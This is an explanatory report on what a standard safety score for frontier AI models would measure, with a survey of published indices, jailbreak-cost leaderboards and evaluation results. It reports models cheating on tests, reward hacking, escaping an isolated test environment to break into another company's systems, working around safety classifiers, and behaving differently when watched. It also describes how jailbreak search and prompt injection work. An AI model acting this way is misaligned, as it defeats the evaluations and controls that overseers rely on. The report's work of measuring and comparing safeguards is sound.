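# A standard safety score for frontier AI models, and what it would take to build one

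## What a safety score for one model and one risk would measure

A safety score for an AI model is a number or grade meant to show how dangerous the model is for one stated risk, such as helping with a biological attack or with hacking. Most of the demand is for scores of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. Several organisations already publish indices and grades for models or the companies that make them, but none of these has become a standard. A regulator who wants to know whether Astra would be more useful than Fable 5.1 to someone planning a biological attack has to read two technical documents, one of them over 200 pages long, and form her own view.

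Those documents are system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model, including its safety test results. A large part of each card covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. Developers compare the results with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one, CB-2, covers a model that can replace the few world-class specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, make a similar distinction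 between helping novices with known threats and helping experts with new ones. The protections that a threshold requires are called safeguards, and they include trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access.

Testers would have to agree on what a single biological misuse score for a frontier model measures before they could reproduce it independently and readers could compare it across developers. The score could measure any of at least four things.

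### Capability, safeguards, propensity, residual risk

Capability is what the model can do, or help a person do, when testers push for its best performance. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "maximal capability evaluations" that look for this upper limit before safeguards are added. The best-known test for biology is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version with 322 questions. Each question presents a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.78%.

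Even this figure reflects both what the model can do and how often it refuses, because a model with trained refusals will decline some of the questions. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is 63.11% on the virology test. On another test, of 60 questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, Astra's raw score was 63.33%, well under the 80% expert mark that OpenAI uses as its indicator. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90.00%, above that mark. A reader who took the raw score as a measure of capability would have concluded that the model fell short of the experts, when a good part of the shortfall came from its safety training.

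The score could instead measure the strength of the safeguards. Testers ask for dangerous help and count how often the model doesn't give it. OpenAI rates 99.8% of Astra's responses to severe biology prompts as safe, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure covers the model's own replies, before any outside monitor acts on them. The same document reports that Astra scores two and a half times the expert average on a virology test. A reader who saw only one of these two results would be alarmed or reassured depending on which one it was.

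The split between capability and safeguards is sharper in hacking. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Irregular, an outside security lab that tested it, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while Sol had solved 34. OpenAI also reports that refusals rose from 59% with Sol to 91.5% with Astra on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use inputs meant to get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A single score would have to rise or fall, but these two results don't show whether Astra is more or less dangerous than Sol.

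Refusal rates also need more care than they usually get, since an attacker can try again. Suppose that each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working. The probability that at least one of ten attempts would work is then 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the deployed product has additional classifiers, but it shows why the success rate per request differs from the rate per determined attacker. In one of its other tests, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as safe only if it resists all of them, which seems a more realistic measure. A model could also get a perfect safeguard score by refusing everything, so OpenAI tracks how often the model avoids refusing harmless biology questions. That figure fell from 0.989 for Sol to 0.978 for Astra.

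Propensity is how often a model does a harmful thing unprompted, as opposed to whether it can. It matters less for biological misuse, because the usual scenario has a human attacker who supplies the intent, but it matters a great deal for hacking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with a case from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to get information that would help them cheat on the test.

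Developers measure propensity in different ways. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Anthropic monitored its new model in internal use and found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These results cannot go on one scale, because OpenAI compared two models on a fixed set of tasks while Anthropic counted events in live work. Propensity is also the quantity most vulnerable to evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

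Residual risk is what most readers probably want from a safety score: the expected harm that remains once capability, safeguards and users are all taken into account. For misuse it has roughly this form, summed over kinds of attacker *a*:

$$R = \sum_a N_a \, b_a \, u_a \, H_a$$

$N_a$ is the number of such attackers who try, $b_a$ the chance that one of them gets the needed help past the safeguards, $u_a$ the amount by which that help raises the chance of a successful attack, and $H_a$ the harm if the attack succeeds. $u_a$ is a form of uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. (A score for hacking would also need a term for harm that the model starts by itself, which would depend on the model's propensity.) Capability tests help estimate $u_a$, and safeguard tests help estimate $b_a$. No test of a model can measure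 $N_a$ or $H_a$. $b_a$ and $u_a$ are also hard to separate, because building a biological weapon is a long project. OpenAI's working assumption is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one leaked answer would help little.

The CSIS explainer uses a ladder to show why the kind of attacker matters so much. Each harmful outcome lies behind a gate at some height, and each actor starts with part of a ladder, built from expertise, money, materials and equipment. A model adds rungs. The same added rungs can bring a trained virologist with a laboratory up to the gate and leave a novice with neither far below it. Anthropic judges the residual risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but still not negligible". This verbal judgment is reasonable, but another tester could not reproduce it.

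### The model or the deployment

A score also has to specify what it applies to, and "the model" is ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky biology and hacking tasks. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Each is a deployment configuration, which is one way of offering a model, with its own users, tools and safeguards.

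Anthropic (2026) had released the previous model the same way in June, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a finding about the weights that therefore applies to both versions. On propensity, Anthropic expected Fable 5's level of alignment to be similar because the underlying model was the same. Capability and propensity therefore depend mostly on the model, while safeguards and residual risk depend on the deployment. A figure for safeguards or residual risk means very little without the configuration it applies to.

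The same model can behave very differently in two configurations. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for authorised defensive security work. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a third, stricter setting. Other differences are smaller. For example, the system that monitors for misaligned behaviour covers most ways of accessing Astra but excludes one of its programming interfaces. For reasons like these, GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed that developers report risk for each deployment.

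The term "bare model" is not precise. To measure capability without refusals, developers use a "helpful-only" version, trained without the safety training. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and several automated tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and ran other tests on the finished model. It noticed that the helpful-only version still refused occasionally. On one protein-prediction task, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, so removing the safeguards does not guarantee a higher score.

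The discussion so far applies to hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. The developer can put filters around a hosted model, monitor accounts, ban users, and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter the weights. They can then run the model without filters or train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

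A safety score can measure the same quantity, residual risk, for hosted and open-weight models, but each kind needs a different test. Evaluators should test a hosted model as its users encounter it, and an open-weight model after a competent person has spent a stated amount of effort removing its safeguards. A rule such as "a model passes if it refuses 99% of severe biology requests" is at least reasonable for a hosted model, but an open-weight model might pass on the day of its release and be circulating a week later in a version that refuses nothing. A rule that considers only capability with the safeguards off suits the open-weight model but ignores the hosted model's safeguards. The line between the two kinds is not perfectly firm, because a thief who copies a hosted model's weights has in effect an open-weight model. This is why Anthropic lists security against weight theft among its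 protections against biological misuse.

### When a score would count as standard

A safety score seems to need five things before anyone could call it standard. It has to measure a defined quantity, every model has to take the same tests, the test conditions have to be fixed, independent testers need enough access to run the tests, and the score needs a stated link to a decision. SecureBio's virology test is about as close as biology has come to a standard score, so it makes a fair trial case.

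The test is a good measure of whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments on paper, and its all-or-nothing marking leaves little room to dispute a score. But this is only part of a model's capability, and the test doesn't measure safeguards. OpenAI uses it as one of four tests for its High level, and Anthropic uses it alongside several others.

It is also one of the few tests that developers share. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results in this area, uses it because an earlier Anthropic system card described it as shared across the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum. This sharing lets readers set Astra's 55.78% beside the 0.58 that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1. Most of the other biology tests in the two models' system cards have no counterpart in the other card.

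The comparison is less secure on the requirement for fixed conditions. Anthropic recently updated its software for running the virology test. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The order of the two models reversed even though the questions and the company running them were the same. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful. That is surely right, but it means the gap of about two points between Astra and Mythos 5.1 is not meaningful either. OpenAI similarly warns that, for its tests of how models handle harmful requests, readers should not generally compare scores from older system cards with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

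SecureBio, an outside tester, ran its own test on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, close to OpenAI's 55.78%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because SecureBio excluded refused questions and OpenAI's lower figure includes them. Access is a harder problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

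The link to a decision is the weakest of the five. Anthropic calls a result on the virology test notable once it reaches the expert average, 0.221. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the level of an expert at the 80th percentile. Both companies' models now score so far above both thresholds that the difference has no practical effect. Crossing either threshold triggers nothing by itself, because the companies decide on safeguards by judging all the evidence, and the safeguards are sometimes stricter than the verdict requires. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 but still restricted its help with dual-use biology research. This was a cautious choice and probably a good one, but a reader could not have worked out the safeguards from the scores.

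### Three positions

People who work on evaluation tend towards one of three views about what this means for a safety score. Few of them state their view as bluntly as the summaries below.

One view is that a single score per risk can be built. Scale AI, which stood to sell the testing, leaned toward this view in early 2025. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a scheme in which a developer tests a model once and may share the results with government safety institutes around the world, and it compares the tests to those that American students take for college. A better argument than this analogy is that developers already reduce the evidence to one grade per risk. Anthropic takes expert red-teaming, a tabletop exercise and a set of automated tests and ends with "CB-1, not CB-2". OpenAI does the same and ends with "High". If companies are going to do this in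 private anyway, a public rule that gives the same grade no matter who applies it would be an improvement. But the present grades depend heavily on caution and expert judgement, and Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. A rule would have to decide such cases without the experts or specify exactly how to use them.

Others hold that only a profile of separate results is defensible. CSIS comes close to this view. It wants evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck the model weakens, the resulting change in speed or scale, the remaining physical obstacles, and any benefit to defenders. It also warns against presenting surface-level scores as complete measures of real-world risk. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR, "There isn't easily a single answer." He was discussing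 whether today's evaluations are sufficient, but his reasons also support a profile, since he said the answer depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who gets access.

This view is hard to dismiss because any formula that merges Astra's 55.78% with its 0.998 has to set how much each one counts, and the right balance depends on the attacker. The safeguard figure is nearly all that matters for a novice who gives up after the first refusal, but it is irrelevant for a government that has stolen the model's weights. An index would have to assume one mix of attackers, and most readers would never see that assumption. Defenders of a single score can fairly reply that a minister or an insurer who receives six numbers will merge them anyway, and will weight them less well.

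The remaining view is that the science does not yet support comparable scores of either sort. In 2024 TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported the worry of Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, that governments and companies were relying heavily on safety tests that did not yet exist. Many more tests exist now, and the worry has shifted to what their results mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that more sources of variance come in as the scope widens from a model to a system to several agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. If they are right, agreement between testers is not enough, because two laboratories could get the same score and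 it might still predict nothing about an actual attack.

None of these sceptics thinks the tests are worthless. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal, and Stosz ranks evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. They doubt how well the tests support comparisons and predictions, and that doubt applies to the profile as much as to the single score. A profile avoids the problem of choosing weights, but it is only as comparable as its entries. Changing the test software moved Claude Opus 5's score on the virology test by four points, twice the gap between Astra and Mythos 5.1, and reporting those two models' results in separate columns would not fix this problem.

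## Scores and grades already published for models and developers

Despite these doubts, by late 2026 at least eight published indices, leaderboards and sets of grades rated the safety of frontier models or of the companies that make them. Some cover one kind of failure, others cover a dozen or more, and only some produce a single number.

### Averages and risk indices

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the simplest score. Its Risk Index is a composite index, a single number computed from several test results by a stated rule, in this case a plain average. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, lists six tests. One uses questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and counts useful answers against the model. The others measure how well the model resists jailbreaks, how overconfident it is on hard academic questions, how easily pressure gets it to lie, how often it deceives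 in text-based scenarios, and how often it does harm in text adventure games. The average runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which was then ahead on nearly all general capability benchmarks, came ninth.

The centre runs every test itself on every model, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two developers' system cards. It is much less clear what the average measures. The jailbreak test is about safeguards, the deception scenarios and the games are about propensity, and overconfidence on exam questions has little to do with misuse. The virology test, the only one of the six about biology, again mixes capability with refusals, and no test is specific to hacking. With equal weights, a model that went from answering all of the virology questions to answering none would improve its index by less than 17 points, so a model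 with weak biological safeguards can offset this by lying less. That may be sensible in a general measure of good behaviour, but a regulator worried about biological weapons would not accept it.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers and gives each model a separate Risk Index for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each index is based on a Capability Score, from tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and a Safety Score, from tests such as refusal rates, jailbreak resistance and honesty. The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the year before that report, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

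Reporting the two underlying scores is useful because a single combined score would not show which of them had changed. Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had far higher Capability Scores than other models but roughly the same Safety Scores. The weak point is the choice of tests. Concordia used two benchmarks of how often models refuse harmful biology requests. On the first, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests, and about a third refused fewer than half. On the second, only 15% refused more than 80%, and about a third refused fewer than a fifth. A Safety Score based only on the first benchmark would therefore rate the same models rather differently from one based only on the second.

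The grades from MLCommons, an industry consortium, are broader still. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots on many hazards at once, most of them far from catastrophic. An early version defined 13 hazard categories and tested for seven of them, using 43,090 prompts that its designers generated from templates. The consortium also released a tool that lets anyone run the test on their own system, which is about as close as any published grade has come to being reproducible by outsiders. But readers can learn very little about any one severe risk from a grade that covers so many hazards.

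### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched the AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard covers only the strength of safeguards, which it expresses in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the figure is what an attacker with FAR.AI's own toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

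Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful requests for *AI Security Leaderboard*, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical and never mention a harmful purpose, because the information is dangerous in itself. Outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are less technical and make the harmful purpose clear. The team then broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. It drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500 by hand.

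Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested the attacks in three rounds. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of half. In the third round, it ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, with a pass mark of 75%.

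| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 hand-built attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's press release, puts the lower bound on the cost for the two unbroken models at $14,200, about 245 times the cost for Grok and 51 times the cost for Gemini. In the cyber domain alone, the cost for Grok was $24.

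The team calculated the dollar figures in two different ways. For Grok and Gemini, the figure is essentially the money the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The team found none for Fable and Sol, so it calculated the least that an attacker would probably have to spend to find one, if one exists. That minimum depends on how long the testers kept going. Ten times as many failed attempts would have made it roughly ten times higher, even with exactly the same safeguards. The figures also depend on query prices, which have nothing to do with safety. If two models fail equally often, the one with the higher price per query will presumably look more secure. Timm and colleagues say the figures are better for comparing models than as absolute prices.

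Even the comparison between Grok and Gemini depends on the attacker's skill. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini. With hand-built jailbreaks the ratio was 1.7, and both models were poorly protected: 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The headline costs all come from the random search, so they describe an attacker with good tools but no skill.

The ranking of the models is more robust than the size of the gaps between them. Timm and colleagues tried other ways of calculating the cost, which changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of random and hand-built attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is the best evidence in any of these indices that a safeguard score can be stable, and it gives reasonable support to the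 view that a single score is possible. But it comes from one team using one set of building blocks, so it doesn't show whether a second laboratory would get the same order.

The automated marking also missed many real jailbreaks. Three graders, all built on a small OpenAI model, scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Five members of FAR.AI's own red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. After a second look at the disagreements, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If misses fell evenly, an attack that worked on every request would register as working on about 76% of them, just above the 75% bar. In biology the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, so the same attack would register at about 67% and fall below the bar.

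The graders probably miss effective attacks less often, since these tend to produce clear answers that are easy to grade. But they must still have missed some universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues accept this and argue that error rates are similar enough across models for the comparison to hold. That seems right for Gemini and Grok. For the strong models, there is hardly any evidence either way. The labellers checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and at first marked only five as real jailbreaks, which is far too few to show how often the graders would miss one.

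The headline cost also pools the five domains, which hides differences between them. Hand-built attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Random search found more universal jailbreaks on the newer model overall. These results suggest that Grok 4.5 is an improvement on pandemic risk but not on hacking, though the biology result calls for some caution given how the graders did in that domain. FAR.AI also publishes the figures by domain, which are much closer to a score for one risk than the total is.

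None of this measures what a model can do once its safeguards fail. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and on topic, but nobody checked whether it was correct. A weak model with no safeguards would score very badly on the leaderboard, even though it might be of little use to an attacker.

### Separate results, left separate

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026. iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, describes 17 benchmarks that mostly concern how models behave as autonomous agents. Both press accounts of the launch report results by benchmark and give no overall score.

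Models differ widely in how often they reward hack, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good result without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each scenario is worth four percentage points, so a single one could explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the gap between either of them and Google.

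The other benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model is processing. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Gray Swan, like OpenAI in one of its own tests, accounts for attackers who try more than once.

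Google's flagship Gemini model did best on prompt injection, and a Gemini model from its cheaper Flash line did worst on reward hacking. The published figures don't show that any single Google model has both traits. The tracker is also of limited use for biological misuse so far. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but the press accounts don't include a figure for how much.

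Scale AI's *Fortress* gives each model a profile of just two numbers. It uses more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, covering weapons of mass destruction, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart. A panel of language models grades the answers against a rubric specific to each prompt. Each model receives an Average Risk Score for the harmful information it provides and an Over-Refusal Score for the harmless requests it refuses. The second score shows when a model looks safe only because it refuses everything. However, Scale AI ranks models by the risk score alone and puts the over-refusal score in parentheses, so a model that refuses half of all harmless chemistry questions could still rank first.

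### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it selected indicators and companies, then gathered evidence on each company for an independent panel of reviewers to assess. The indicators go well beyond tests. In the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), they included watermarking, user privacy, protection of safeguards against fine-tuning (further training that can strip them out), the company's own dangerous-capability evaluations, and results on public safety benchmarks. Axios summarized the main news from the summer edition in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The edition also highlighted companies that once broadly prohibited military work and now seek it.

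No test of a model could have detected that, and a panel can weigh non-numerical evidence. But nobody can reproduce the grade, and another panel with the same file might reasonably reach a different one. A company grade also cannot distinguish between deployment configurations, such as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It gives some useful evidence of how carefully a developer is likely to treat its next model, but it doesn't show how much the current one would help an attacker.

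Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. It argued that businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy an open-weight model and can build in the controls their setting requires. It added that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is also a risk.

The complaint has some merit. A developer that releases its weights has almost no way to satisfy an indicator for protecting safeguards against fine-tuning, however careful it is otherwise. If the index is meant to grade a company's conduct, the indicator penalizes a business model. The penalty is fair if the index is meant to grade risk, because the freedom that lets a bank add controls also lets an attacker remove them, which Mistral's reply doesn't address. A company grade combines conduct and risk, so a reader cannot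 tell how much of a low mark comes from each.

### Where the rankings disagree

| Score | What it rates | How results become a score | Main weakness as a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Models | Plain average of six tests | Mixes safeguards, propensity and overconfidence |
| Concordia AI, Risk Index | Models, by risk | Capability and safety scores for each of four risks | Depends heavily on the choice of tests |
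| MLCommons, AILuminate | Chatbots | Grade across many hazards | Too broad for one severe risk |
| Timm and colleagues, AI Security Leaderboard | Safeguards of hosted models | Dollars to find one universal jailbreak | Top of the scale reflects the testers' spending |
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models, mostly as agents | Reported benchmark by benchmark | No stated link to a decision |
| Scale AI, Fortress | Safeguards | Risk score, with over-refusal beside it | Ranks on only one of its two numbers |
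| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Companies | Judgement of a review panel | Another panel could not reproduce it |

Grok 4.7 ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 93.31, behind two Claude models. It ranks near the bottom in Gray Swan's tests, where it exploited loopholes about half the time. Both results can be correct, because a model can resist attackers well and still do its work dishonestly. But a company choosing a model for unsupervised work could see the F5 score on a page headed "security" and buy a model that often cheats.

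The F5 result is harder to reconcile with FAR.AI's, since both concern security and FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the weakest of its four models. xAI may have repaired its safeguards between versions 4.5 and 4.7, or the two sets of tests may cover different weaknesses. Nobody has published results from both sets of tests on the same version, so readers can't tell which explanation is correct.

Rankings can change even when one laboratory runs all the tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed frontier models for the network company Cisco and found that their ranking depended on whether the test used single prompts or conversations of several turns. Most widely used benchmarks report only single-prompt results, so a developer could move up a ranking without making its models any harder to attack in a long conversation.

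The published results also agree to some extent. Claude and GPT models showed low risk in Concordia's indices, resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, and took the first seven places in Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark. Claude models also led the Center for AI Safety's index and F5's. Because the methods vary so much, this agreement is unlikely to be an accident. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more time on safety. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences.

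The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rankings suggests, because some of them share inputs. The Future of Life Institute's winter edition used the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks as one of its indicators, and both the centre and Concordia use the MASK honesty test. The scores also do little to separate the leading models from one another, though they distinguish well-protected models from poorly protected ones quite reliably. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, has Fable 5 and Sol tied and gives only a lower bound for each, so it would be almost no help to a government deciding whether to license one of them.

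### Settings, access and consequences

Every index here that an outside group runs itself does better than the system cards on one requirement, giving all models the same tests. Keeping the conditions the same has been harder. FAR.AI describes its conditions as identical, and they nearly are, but in the first round it ran Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning and Grok and Gemini at high. It allowed Fable 5 and Sol up to 128,000 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), Grok 4.5 up to 30,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 8,192. Timm and colleagues give reasons to think that none of this changed the ranking. Their report at least records the settings, so another laboratory could check.

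Results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested its four models in the week of 13 July 2026. By the end of September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had succeeded the two models that did best. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out and to revise the attacks as methods change. Both are necessary, but scores from the revised attacks won't be comparable with earlier ones unless the team also retests the old models.

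FAR.AI sent requests through the same programming interfaces that paying customers use, so it didn't need permission, and no developer could choose which results to release. But a paying customer sees only one deployment configuration. FAR.AI could test Fable 5 but not its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It also couldn't test a helpful-only version, so it couldn't tell how dangerous an answer would be if someone got past the safeguards. Outsiders with ordinary accounts can therefore produce a good safeguard score, but they will struggle to produce a capability score for any model that refuses.

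Most of these indices are weakest at informing decisions. An index value of 33.6 is not tied to any action, and an average of six tests provides neither a probability of harm nor a level at which someone should act. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called for better probabilistic metrics and the use of established risk management principles.

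FAR.AI has made the most serious attempt to set such a level. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discoverable jailbreak from its set should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI deliberately kept the standard modest, requiring only defences that other developers already run in their products, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard, and no expert panel is needed to establish this. A pass means much less than a fail, because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are among the most powerful known. A model could meet the standard and still be vulnerable to them.

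## Running the same test in the same way on every model

FAR.AI ran its four models with different reasoning settings and output limits, but these differences probably didn't change the models' ranking. Two other results from 2026 changed enormously with choices that few readers would notice. One depended on how the testers counted cheating, and the other on the harness, which is the software, tools and memory that testers wrap around a model.

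### How much one choice can change a result

METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results, METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same harness.

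METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

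At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer noted. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

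It isn't obvious which rule is right. Marking a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding it leaves only the runs in which the model didn't cheat, which are unlikely to be typical. In a hacking test, finding a hole in the test environment is itself a small act of hacking, so marking it as a failure gives a lower danger score to a model that is good at finding such holes. A standard could use METR's usual rule for the main figure and publish the cheating rate and the results under the other two rules beside it. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats.

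The harness case comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It measures general capability and has no direct bearing on weapons or hacking, but it shows how much a harness can affect results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses on the same set of games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

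| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

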